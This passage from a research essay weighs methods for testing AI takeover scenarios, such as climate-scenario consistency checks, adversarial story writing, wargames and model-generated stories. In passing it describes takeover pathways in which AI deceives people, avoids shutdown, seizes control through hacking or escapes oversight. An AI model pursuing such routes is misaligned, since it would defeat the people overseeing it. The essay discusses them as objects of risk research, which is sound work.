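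The four main storylines differed widely in consistency, although the IPCC had presented them as equals. Storylines with highly carbon-intensive development were underrepresented, even though they were consistent. They correspond to a sparse cell that passes the check for takeover scenarios.

The study grew out of Schweizer's 2010 doctoral dissertation. Schweizer's *Energy Fellowship Report* says that in this earlier version, highly carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent and stayed so when the judgments behind the scores changed. Some of these futures might have produced more emissions than any the IPCC had discussed. This robustness matters because in the 16-cell takeover example, changing one score by one point was enough to rescue the flash economy.

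The low-emission A1T scenarios became much more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on the energy system. Girod had already compared A1T with other published baselines and judged its emissions too low for a world without climate policy. Both results suggest that A1T, one of the two scenarios that governments promoted in Katmandu, needed policies that the instructions had formally ruled out.

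The consistency check could not show why the carbon-intensive futures were neglected. Schweizer attributes the neglect to people's tendency to imagine futures that too closely resemble the trends of their own day. Global emissions per dollar of economic output had fallen steadily during the 1990s, so a move back toward coal would have looked odd to someone writing in 1998. This is a social explanation different from political pressure, and it is close to an honest mistake about plausibility, since the writers may have believed that the trend would continue.

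In *Telling better stories*, a comment on the study, Kemp-Benedict (2012) judged the method useful for the next round of climate scenarios, and even more useful when combined with techniques that ensure diversity. Ranking by consistency alone can put dozens of near-identical combinations at the top.

### A million and a half combinations

Climate researchers used cross-impact balance again while developing the next generation of scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, so this time the check could influence the set of scenarios before it was final.

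Researchers asked 74 experts which factors would make it harder to cut emissions or to adapt to a warmer climate. The 25 who replied in time supplied 13 factors, including income, population, education and the quality of governance. Each factor could follow a low, medium or high trend, which gives 3<sup>13</sup>, or 1,594,323, combinations. Another 19 experts then scored how the factors influence one another. Scoring every influence required 1,404 judgments, so each expert scored only the part they knew about.

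A perfectly consistent combination gets an inconsistency score of 0, and the worst ones scored 93 or more. The researchers kept the 1,000 most consistent combinations, all with scores of 9 or below. These make up about 0.06 percent of the total, a much smaller share than the quarter of cells that passed in the 16-cell takeover example.

The plan called for five types of pathway, defined by how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to climate change.

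| Type of pathway | Share of the 1,000 combinations |
|---|---|
| Both low, both medium or both high (three types) | 850 |
| One hard and the other easy (two types) | 150 |

Keeping only the crowded types would have excluded both of the mixed ones. In one of these, innovation makes energy clean while bad governance leaves many people poor and exposed to climate damage. This combination is easy to overlook because technical progress and good government usually seem to go together, but the experts' scores allowed it.

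The figures 850 and 150 depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries between types and how they weighted the factors, and they are not probabilities. With different weights, more combinations counted as mixed. The researchers also had enough answers to split them into two panels and run the analysis twice. Most of the main patterns, including the importance of governance, appeared both times, but the results for the role of innovation differed between panels. With only one panel, researchers studying takeover scenarios couldn't tell which of their results would change with a second.

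### Several routes to the same emissions

*The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios* (Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer, 2016) quotes a warning that adding detail to a story makes it seem more probable to most people and makes it harder for them to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome.

To find those other ways, they grouped the inputs of a model of the world economy into seven sets, such as productivity growth, energy efficiency and the availability of low-carbon technology. Each set had two or three alternatives, and they ran every combination, producing 432 scenarios. They then selected the runs with high total CO2 emissions and used an algorithm to look for a combination of inputs that most of these runs shared.

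The algorithm normally finds the most obvious route first. Guivarch and her colleagues then relabeled the runs on that route as no longer interesting and searched again, repeating this until fewer than half the runs in any new group had high emissions. Keeping the relabeled runs in the data steered the algorithm away from them. Deleting them could have let the next group spread into the space they left and overlap with the first.

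High emissions occurred with both fast and slow growth in income per person across the 432 model runs. A set of scenarios that paired high emissions only with fast growth would therefore leave out a possible combination. All the runs came from one model and assumed no climate policy, so they show that high emissions can occur with slow growth in that model, but not how likely this is in the real world.

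The same procedure would work for takeover scenarios in principle. Once someone has described a takeover by one suddenly superintelligent system, the next search would exclude scenarios that resemble it. But no existing model takes assumptions about AI as inputs and calculates whether a takeover follows.

### What happened in the 2000s

Unlike takeover scenarios, climate emissions scenarios have been checked against real outcomes. In *Carbon dioxide emission-intensity in climate projections*, Pretis and Roser (2017) compared the scenarios with emission intensity measured after 2000, which is the amount of fossil-fuel CO2 the world emits per dollar of economic output.

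| | Average change per year, 2000 to 2010 |
|---|---|
| Measured | +0.37% |
| A1B | −0.10% |
| A2 | −0.31% |
| A1FI | −0.97% |
| B1 | −1.17% |
| A1T | −1.20% |
| B2 | −1.51% |

All six highlighted scenarios projected a decline in emissions per dollar, but an increase occurred. Of the 39 scenarios that Pretis and Roser examined, only four projected an increase, and only two of those projected a larger one than actually occurred. The six IPCC scenarios from 1992 had also all projected a decline. Earlier studies that Pretis and Roser cite found that total emissions stayed within the range of the scenarios, but toward its upper end.

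Schweizer notes that the consistency results for the neglected carbon-intensive future anticipated the finding that emissions were tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered. But this was not a blind prediction, because the studies reporting that finding came out between 2006 and 2008, before the dissertation was finished, and the people supplying the judgments could have known about the trend.

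A coal-heavy storyline would also suggest the wrong cause for the measured increase. Most of the gap between the scenarios and reality came from unexpectedly fast economic growth in Asia and Russia. Emission intensity fell in China and Russia during the decade, but global intensity can still rise if high-intensity economies grow fastest. Suppose a $90 billion economy emits 0.2 kilograms per dollar and a $10 billion economy emits 1 kilogram per dollar, for an average of 0.28. If the first economy's intensity falls to 0.18 and the second's falls to 0.8, but the second economy triples in size, the average rises to about 0.34.

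A1FI, which governments had labeled fossil-intensive, was further from the actual change than A1B was. So the decade's data showed that the published set of scenarios had underestimated one trend, but they did not confirm any particular neglected scenario.

### The dispute over the highest emissions

Later scenario sets prominently featured very high emissions. In SSP5-8.5, one of the five scenarios in the IPCC's 2021 report, CO2 emissions double by 2050 and more than triple by 2100, as I4CE's *Where do the five new IPCC scenarios come from?* explains. Studies of climate damage had already commonly used an earlier version, RCP8.5, and many called it "business as usual".

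Critics then argued that this future was too unlikely for such a role. *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal* (2017) traced the high emissions to energy models in which the world returns to coal later in the century. These models assumed that better technology would make vast coal deposits worth mining, an assumption with little support in the industry's history. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the highest-emissions pathway was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper.

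Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 in the same year. They pointed out that total CO2 emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of the scenario, and they considered it a useful guide up to the middle of the century. The two sides were partly discussing different periods. Emission pathways start close together and separate later, so fifteen years of good agreement is weak evidence about whether emissions will triple by 2100, with a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

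The carbon-intensive cell went from underrepresented to, in the critics' view, overused within about twenty years. Its assumptions of continued coal plant construction, no climate policy and expensive clean energy are as consistent with one another now as they were in 2000. But they became less likely to hold because solar power became cheap and governments introduced climate policies.

For takeover scenarios, a consistent but empty cell therefore shows that the set of stories has a gap, not that such a takeover is likely. Planners would need other evidence before moving money or staff toward preventing it. They should also avoid the opposite mistake of treating a once-neglected scenario as the standard example because it is now readily available to everyone.

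### Where the comparison with AI takeover fails

Pretis and Roser could test the climate scenarios because national statistics record economic output and fuel use every year. They found that 37 of 39 scenarios were too low. No such record exists for AI takeovers, only indirect signs such as the size of one AI company's lead over the others.

The experts who scored the climate factors also had a long record of past trends. They could look up what usually happens to birth rates when more girls finish school, or to energy use when incomes rise. Ten of the 13 factors in the later study could be expressed in numbers, and the experts received data and projections for many of them. The other three, innovation, governance and the pace of energy technology, had to be described in words. So does nearly every variable in a takeover scenario. With no past takeoffs to consult, experts would have to rely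 more on familiar stories.

The IPCC scenarios were also designed as a set, with a few storylines meant to cover the range of possible emissions, so a missing type counted as a defect. People mostly wrote AI takeover stories one at a time, to make an argument or explain a worry, and none of them promised to cover the full range of possibilities. Gaps should therefore be more common among takeover stories than among the IPCC scenarios, even if nobody is biased against the missing scenarios.

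## Commissioning and attacking stories for the empty combinations

A good takeover story might be possible for an empty cell even if nobody has had a reason to write one. Researchers could test this by paying people to write one and asking critics to look for flaws in it. Martin's four new scenarios show that an insider can fill gaps quickly, but they were not tested by critics or compared with stories from the crowded cells. The comparison matters because many published takeover stories might also fail under the same criticism.

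### How the experiment would work

This method is sometimes called adversarial scenario generation. Nobody seems to have run a full version on AI takeovers, but it could go like this:

1. Researchers choose several sparse cells, plus several dense cells as controls, and fix the definition of each.
2. Each writer gets one sparse cell and one dense cell, in random order, without being told which is which. All writers have the same time, word limit and instructions, and they may not reuse a published plot.
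3. Critics name the weakest step in each story and explain why it would fail.
4. The writer repairs that step and records every new assumption. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, perhaps three times.
5. Judges who do not know the purpose of the experiment rate the finished stories.

Every writer works on both kinds of cell, so a talented writer helps both groups equally. Writers who give up have to report it, which supplies the failed attempts missing from the published record. If 15 of 20 writers abandon the fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned takeover and only two abandon their control story, that is already evidence for the plausibility explanation.

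Critics need a common procedure too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to a catastrophe into steps such as the first failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it and the failure to recover. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not carry over to the next. In a story where a narrow AI, superhuman only at hacking, seizes control, a critic might accept that it could break into most computers but ask why people don't disconnect them. The writer could reply that hospitals and power stations can no longer run without those computers. That reply adds an assumption, which the critic can attack in the next round.

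Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that blocking one pathway leaves others open. Defeating one story therefore doesn't rule out the combination it illustrates, so several writers should attempt each combination.

Sarma and colleagues recommend similar attacks on the core assumptions of influential AI forecasts, carried out by institutions independent of the organizations whose futures are being predicted. Critics of takeover stories should also come from outside the schools of thought that produced them, because someone who has defended the "brain in a box" scenario for ten years may criticize the control stories too gently.

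### What each result would mean

| Result | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| Sparse-cell stories survive as well as the controls | Writers neglected the cell |
| They start out worse but catch up after a repair or two | The cell takes more effort to write about, which lowers its writing rate |
| They need more special assumptions in every round | The takeover is implausible |
| Repairs keep turning them into dense-cell stories | The takeover is implausible as defined |
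| Both groups collapse | The dense cells are weaker than their popularity suggests, and the gap remains unexplained |

The first result would not show that the neglect matters, so judges should also say whether preventing the takeover would require different measures from those needed to prevent the takeovers in published stories.

The number of added assumptions gives a rough idea of how much plausibility explains a gap. Suppose the control stories need three assumptions and the sparse-cell stories need six, and each assumption has a 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it. The control stories keep 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 34 percent, of their original probability, and the sparse-cell stories keep 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or 12 percent. If the two kinds of story were equally likely before the repairs, the controls are now about 2.9 times as likely. In the earlier example of 32 and 8 stories,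 that would account for most of the fourfold difference, leaving a writing ratio of about 1.4 to 1.

However, this compares individual stories, while a cell's probability is the total for all the ways such a takeover could happen. Five routes with a 2 percent chance each are together as likely as one with a 10 percent chance, so researchers should also count the distinct plots the writers find for each cell.

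Finding "no difference" in survival rates requires many stories. With 20 stories in each group and about half of them surviving, the margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points. With 100 in each group, it is still 14 points.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

A 2025 RAND study may be the closest anyone has come to the writing and attacking steps. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the design in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate to kill everyone. They considered only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

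The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, mainly because there are too many people and they are too widely dispersed. They could not rule out extinction by pathogens, although survivors would isolate themselves, and even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Deliberately heating the planet was the strongest of the three candidates. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls it a true extinction threat that could falsify the hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental.

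These results carry some weight because the team were skeptics who expected to find nothing, yet reported two scenarios they couldn't dismiss. That makes it less likely that they were swayed by a good story. But the same three people built and judged the scenarios, they had no control scenarios, and all three threats were already famous. So although the study shows how hard skeptics can attack a scenario, it can't show whether neglected scenarios do worse than popular ones.

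The team also identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

A takeover doesn't require human extinction. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, no system aims to kill anyone, and surviving people can keep the machines running. The RAND team concluded that extinction by the three methods it examined would not be plausible unless somebody intended it, but that conclusion has little bearing on stories such as Critch and Tsimerman's, in which robots let agriculture lapse.

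One reply to the study resembles a repair. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once humans have lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked to find the last survivors. This removes much of the difficulty at the end of the story but assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is what a takeover scenario has to explain. A log of assumptions would reveal this kind of repair, which moves the hard step to a part of the story the critic isn't examining.

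### What happened when skeptics and worried experts argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer confrontation in April and May 2023, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It involved 11 people skeptical of existential risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned about it. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of the population or economy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

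The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The participants and organizers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and more careful ones on four.

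| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics: chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants: the same question | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarize the other's best arguments well. Resolving one of the best cruxes, whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

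If eight weeks of argument hardly changed anyone's overall estimate, reading a ten-page story probably won't either. Asking judges for the absolute probability of each story would therefore mostly measure which camp they belong to, since the camps' final medians differ by a factor of more than 160. Judges should instead compare stories, for example by dividing 100 points among them on the assumption that some takeover has happened.

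The raters should also work separately. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because people treat a trusted peer's change of mind as evidence. This is usually reasonable, but in an experiment it would make ten ratings worth closer to two or three independent ones.

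It makes sense to use both superforecasters and domain experts as judges. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy*, a follow-up to the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. If both preferred the control stories to the sparse-cell ones, the result would be hard to attribute to one group's worldview.

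Critics would raise the same objections as the skeptics in the 2023 project, who argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The first and third objections apply to takeovers in nearly every cell, so they would lower nearly all the ratings without helping to explain why some cells are empty. Critics should therefore concentrate on what is wrong with a particular combination.

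### Wargames

The RAND team analyzed scenarios on paper, although The Sociable described the study as wargaming. In a wargame, players with opposing aims make decisions in turn, and their moves produce the story. No single writer can gloss over a weak step, because an opponent will usually try to exploit it.

The best-documented AI example is probably Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act for governments and AI companies while facilitators decide what their moves achieve. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues described the patterns facilitators had noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilizing, and avoiding catastrophe usually took cooperation between rivals. The facilitators' impressions are weaker evidence than a comparison of games with different starting conditions would be.

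Kokotajlo's team ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027* and got comments from more than 100 people. Few takeover stories have been tested this much before publication. Comparing *AI 2027* with a sparse-cell story that someone wrote in a week would be unfair, which is another reason to commission the controls from scratch.

A wargame could test a sparse cell directly. One version would start with a single AI system far ahead of the rest, and another with twenty systems that are equally capable after a sudden jump. Facilitators would record how often they had to intervene to keep each game within its cell. Fast, multipolar takeovers would look unstable if one of the twenty systems kept defeating the others by the second turn.

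But the rules alone could produce this result. If a leading system gets a research bonus every turn, the game will have a single winner, whatever would happen in reality. Players may also act out stories they have read, and human players can't show what a system much smarter than them would do. Researchers would need to repeat the games under several sets of rules, preferably written by people who disagree about takeoff.

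### An attack on the gradual scenarios

Critics have already attacked stories in the dense cells. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines two scenarios of slow catastrophe. One is gradual disempowerment, by Kulveit and colleagues. In the other, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations accumulate until society collapses.

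Jedlička's main objection is that both scenarios contain plenty of positive feedback, in which one harm makes the next one worse, but no negative feedback, in which harm provokes a response that slows it down. People lose their jobs, their influence and eventually their institutions without putting up meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people form opinions about what is happening to them, organize, and fight back.

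People may also react before the harm arrives. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Belief that AI is about to take over could similarly set off strikes, bans or violent conflict while AI is still fairly weak. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of break in society, which is caused by the expectation of a technological threshold.

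A defender of gradual disempowerment could answer this objection by saying that opposition fails because people have lost their leverage. Employers who no longer need workers can ignore a strike. This answer works well for the later part of the story but less well for the beginning, when companies still depend on workers and governments still depend on taxpayers. The defender then has to explain why people don't resist while they still can, perhaps because each country fears falling behind the others. Most slow takeover stories already include competitive pressure, so relying on it here seems to make the story only slightly less plausible, though the pressure has to last for many years.

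Jedlička uses historical examples to illustrate mechanisms and does not measure how often public opposition has stopped a profitable technology. The critique therefore shows that the slow scenarios leave out something important, but not how much less likely this makes them. Jedlička also says the scenarios are unlikely to unfold exactly as described, but that is true of every detailed scenario, so critics in the experiment should have to name a step that would probably fail.

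The critique does show that many stories in a crowded cell can share a serious weakness. If commissioned stories about slow, multipolar takeovers kept failing at the same point, something other than plausibility would explain part of that cell's popularity.

### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the exercise around and ask how humanity might survive. They begin with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, one of the premises has to be false, and they describe two ways for each to fail:

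- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some systems may have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four kinds of survival fail. Cappelen and colleagues use this structure to make rough estimates of the overall risk. If each kind has a 50 percent chance once the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the chance of destruction is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 percent.

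Critics can use the list to ask four questions of every takeover story: why progress did not stall, why nobody banned the technology, why the AI had bad goals, and why people failed to catch it. As in Martin's comparison, the second and fourth are harder to answer for slow takeovers than for fast ones.

The answers also show where the list reflects familiar stories. A narrow hacking system could take over despite a technical plateau, because it never becomes extremely powerful in general. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Critics who used only these four questions might miss what is distinctive about the stories in these cells.

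The time span also matters. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics, stress that they are considering possible alignment failures over thousands of years. A safeguard with a 99 percent chance of lasting through each century has only about a 74 percent chance of lasting through thirty. So survival can also depend on a long series of things going right, as one of the concerned participants in the forecasting project pointed out. Whether takeover or survival looks unlikely depends partly on which one someone has broken into steps.

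### Why a better story can be a less likely one

The biggest problem with the experiment is that repairing a story adds detail, which makes the story less probable but often more convincing.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

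Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent in the first group and 0.47 percent in the second. Adding a cause more than tripled the mean estimate, even though the second question left out any suspension that happened without an invasion.

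Suppose a story begins with many AI systems jointly seizing the power grid. A critic asks how they got access to it, and the writer adds a wave of cyberattacks that persuades governments to put AI in charge of the grid. The revised story is less probable than the original premise, because the premise could come true in other ways, but judges may well find it more convincing. If sparse-cell stories need six repairs and the controls need three, the sparse-cell stories get more of these persuasive details. The extra details, added because the stories were implausible, could raise their ratings to match those of the controls, and researchers would wrongly conclude that writers had neglected these scenarios.

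Good writing causes a similar problem, because a skilled novelist can make almost any premise seem natural for ten pages. Giving each writer both kinds of cell helps, but a skilled writer may improve a poor premise more than a good one, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

To reduce these effects, an editor could cut all the final stories to the same length and number of causal steps. Someone other than the author could also write an outline of each story that includes the added assumptions but leaves out the characters and scenery, and a second group of judges could rate the outlines. If the sparse-cell stories do as well as the controls in full but much worse than them in outline, their success is mostly due to the writing. The outlines can't replace the full stories, though, because they can hide contradictions.

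The wording of the question matters too. In one problem, Tversky and Kahneman found that the share of people making the error fell from 65 to 25 percent when the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, instead of what percentage did. Judges could imagine 100 worlds in which AI has taken over and say in how many of them it happened roughly as the outline describes.

Having judges estimate each step separately and multiply the results can make a story look too unlikely. Ten steps with an 80 percent chance each give the whole story about an 11 percent chance, and critics can usually find another step to add, which lowers the figure further. If judges rate steps, the stories they compare should have the same number of steps, and a step should count as satisfied if anything else could have produced the same effect.

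Finally, several writers should develop each outline independently. If the ratings vary more between writers than between cells, the experiment is mainly measuring the writers' skill, and detecting a difference between cells will take many more stories. Paying people to write and repair hundreds of stories would be expensive, which is one reason to consider using language models as writers.

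## What scenarios generated by language models can show

Generating takeover stories with a language model would be cheap. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, generated 3,800 opening chapters of novels for about $200, or roughly five cents each. At that price, a thousand stories for each of the eight cells in the original table would cost a little over $400, and researchers could repeat this for each new model.

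Language models learned about AI takeover from the stories being tested. They are first trained to predict text, so their output tends to follow the proportions in their training data. In the example of 32 and 8 stories, a model trained only on those 40 would put about 80 percent of its own stories in the dense cell. It would do so whether takeovers of that kind are more likely or writers merely prefer them, so its output would have a likelihood ratio of 1, like the original count.

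Real models are also trained on text about economics, computer security and military coups, and they can reason about how these subjects relate to a takeover. The stories they write without instructions about the kind of takeover may therefore contain some evidence about plausibility, but the stories alone don't show how much.

Sampling can also widen the gap between a dense cell and a sparse one. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely continuations, and a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two options. If choosing a cell worked like choosing a single word, a model that had learned odds of 4 to 1 would write 16 stories in the dense cell for every one in the sparse cell.

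### Asking 241 models about the risk

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers about the risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and also gave a 90 percent interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. The 3,330 calls cost about $35.

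| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models agreed with one another far more closely than the researchers did, and the newer half of the models agreed more closely than the older half. Estimates rose with price, from about 7 percent for a typical cheap model to about 13 percent for a typical expensive one. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the intervals.

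The most likely cause was loss of control over AI in 88 percent of the answers, competitive pressure in 10 percent, organizational failures in 1 percent, and malicious use in almost none. By contrast, the safety researchers surveyed in 2020 rated deliberate misuse about as likely as each of the takeover scenarios on their list.

However, Kauk asked models to choose among four causes defined in the prompt, not to write stories. Loss of control covered flawed objectives, drifting goals, power-seeking and deception, so it included both outer and inner misalignment. Its definition didn't mention takeoff speed or the number of systems. Competitive pressure included companies automating labor until society depends on AI, so a model drawing on Production Web could reasonably have picked either cause. The 88 percent therefore can't be divided among the cells of the scenario space.

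Asking for a single cause also makes opinion look more lopsided than it may be. If every model assigned a 40 percent probability to loss of control and 20 percent to each of the other causes, they would all choose loss of control.

Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments. The models referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations, and may have done so more often in reasoning that Kauk did not analyze. The training data may have included the survey question and people's published answers. One would also expect the answers to vary as little as they do if the models were averaging what people have written, with later training shaping the result. Newer models may agree more closely because they share more data or similar training methods. Kauk does not rule out that capable models draw partly on knowledge of their own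 abilities, and suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

A panel of 241 models would provide less information than three independent answers if the models' answers were as strongly correlated as the errors of the 21 AI judges mentioned earlier (0.36).

### How similar machine-written stories are

Kauk's models answered a multiple-choice question, and models might show more variety when they write freely. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested this with 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. For each prompt, the study used two human stories of 200 to 300 words. The two were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have borrowed from the other. Ten models then wrote two stories each from the same prompts.

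D K and Hatzel compared the stories in sets of three, asking which of two stories had a plot closer to the third's. Human annotators judged 100 of these sets and agreed with one another 86 percent of the time. For the full comparison, software broke each story into themes, actions and outcomes and measured the overlap. Its choices matched the human judgments 82 percent of the time.

When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, that candidate was closer to the reference 80 to 90 percent of the time for most models. When the reference and one candidate were both by humans, the human candidate was closer only 30.8 percent of the time, so a human story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's. This can happen if the models' stories are near the middle of the range, just as most houses in a town may be closer to the main square than to one another.

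A model's typical takeover story could likewise resemble many published ones while the model fails to produce the unusual plots needed to fill the sparse cells. Simple remedies did little to increase variety. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier machine-written stories and asked for one as different as possible, but the results still resembled one another much more than they resembled human stories. Raising the temperature clearly helped only one model, a version taken from an early stage of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

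Post-training therefore seems to make the output more uniform. If so, free output depends on which stories developers and their raters rewarded, as well as on *p* and *w*.

Giving a model many identities is another possible remedy. For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) recruited 644 writers, about half native English speakers and the rest with 34 other first languages. Each wrote metaphors for four experiences, such as a boring class or a messy room. Dong and Yakura then had three models play every writer, using details such as age, education, income, politics and first language.

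Diversity was measured by how far each metaphor was from the average of the others in its pool. Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, including one whose writers had received ideas from an AI. The most diverse simulation reached 75.3 percent of the diversity of people working without AI. Having the simulated writers think in their first languages narrowed the gap but did not close it. At the highest temperature, one model's output became more diverse partly because about one in seven of its words was not a real word.

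Writers who received ideas from an AI produced metaphors that were more alike, while those who used it only to polish their explanations kept nearly all their variety. Researchers who pay people to write takeover stories should therefore ask them not to use AI to develop the plots.

Dong and Yakura caution that the gap may not carry over to more complex tasks, and a scenario is much longer than a metaphor. Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in both experiments, but they may not produce more varied scenarios, since D K and Hatzel found that the large commercial models converged on a generic kind of story.

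### Richer prompts

Wilkens got a different result with novels. Some of the 3,800 chapters came from a one-line request for the first chapter of a novel in a given genre. For the others, Wilkens asked the model for original, prize-worthy writing, had it plan the chapter first, and gave it a short biography of an imaginary author who resembled a real one. The table shows the average similarity between texts in each group, so a lower number means more variety.

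| Genre | Human novels | Machine, one-line prompt | Machine, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-nominated fiction | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.580 |
| Science fiction | 0.653 | 0.665 | 0.601 |
| Mystery | 0.647 | 0.657 | 0.610 |

In Wilkens's study, chapters generated from detailed prompts varied more than the human novels did. D K and Hatzel compared plots and gave the people and the models the same short prompts, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Wilkens's measure mixes content, form and style, so chapters could differ in voice and setting while following similar plots.

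Much of the variety probably came from the biographies. Prize-style chapters written from the same biography had an average similarity of 0.71, higher than with the one-line prompt. Dong and Yakura also used personal details, but theirs were mostly demographic, whereas Wilkens's biographies described a career and a way of writing. That might explain why only the biographies added variety, although Wilkens did not test the parts of the prompt separately.

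The choice of biographies would affect how often each kind of takeover story gets written. A hundred imaginary AI safety bloggers would probably reproduce the existing schools, while a hundred imaginary port managers, fraud investigators and historians of coups might not. Researchers would at least know how these imaginary writers were selected, which they don't know about the writers of the published stories.

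Telling a model to write as if it were 2013, the year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, may not stop the famous stories from influencing what it writes. Wilkens told a model to write as if in a particular year between 2005 and 2016, and the instruction made no measurable difference. That was a weak test, because prize-winning novels hardly changed over the period, but it gives no reason to expect such an instruction to work.

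### What each explanation predicts

Several other designs might still be informative. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a sparse cell.

| Design | If plausibility explains the gap | If writing rates explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a cell for each story | Stories for the sparse cell break down or slide into other cells | They hold up as well as stories for a dense cell |
| Generate stories blind, then remove near-copies | The sparse cell gives few distinct plots | It gives about as many as a dense cell |
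| Search possible chains of events with a logic solver | No short chain leads to the sparse cell | Chains of similar length lead to both cells |
| Have simulated experts fill in a cross-impact matrix | The sparse cell fails the consistency check in most runs | It passes in most runs |
| Train one model with takeover stories and one without | Both models favor the dense cell | Only the model trained with the stories favors it |

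### Assigning the cell

If researchers request 200 stories for every cell, they set the number of stories themselves, so the evidence has to come from what happens in the stories. Critics can look for flaws in each story and count the assumptions needed to fix them, as they would with stories by human writers. One model can write for every cell, which removes differences in talent between writers, but researchers should repeat the exercise with several models in case one has an unusual weakness.

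A language model will nearly always produce a story, even when a human writer might give up, so critics have to identify the stories that fail. At least some of the critics should be people, because a model trained on the published stories may rate familiar plots as more convincing.

Another sign of failure is a story that ends in a different cell from the one assigned. For example, a model might begin a fast, multipolar takeover with twenty systems but have one of them defeat the rest by the end. If 150 of 200 stories for that cell ended this way, but only 20 of 200 stories for a dense cell ended outside it, the combination of fast and multipolar might be unstable. But the shift could also come from the model's learned tendency to write the brain-in-a-box plot.

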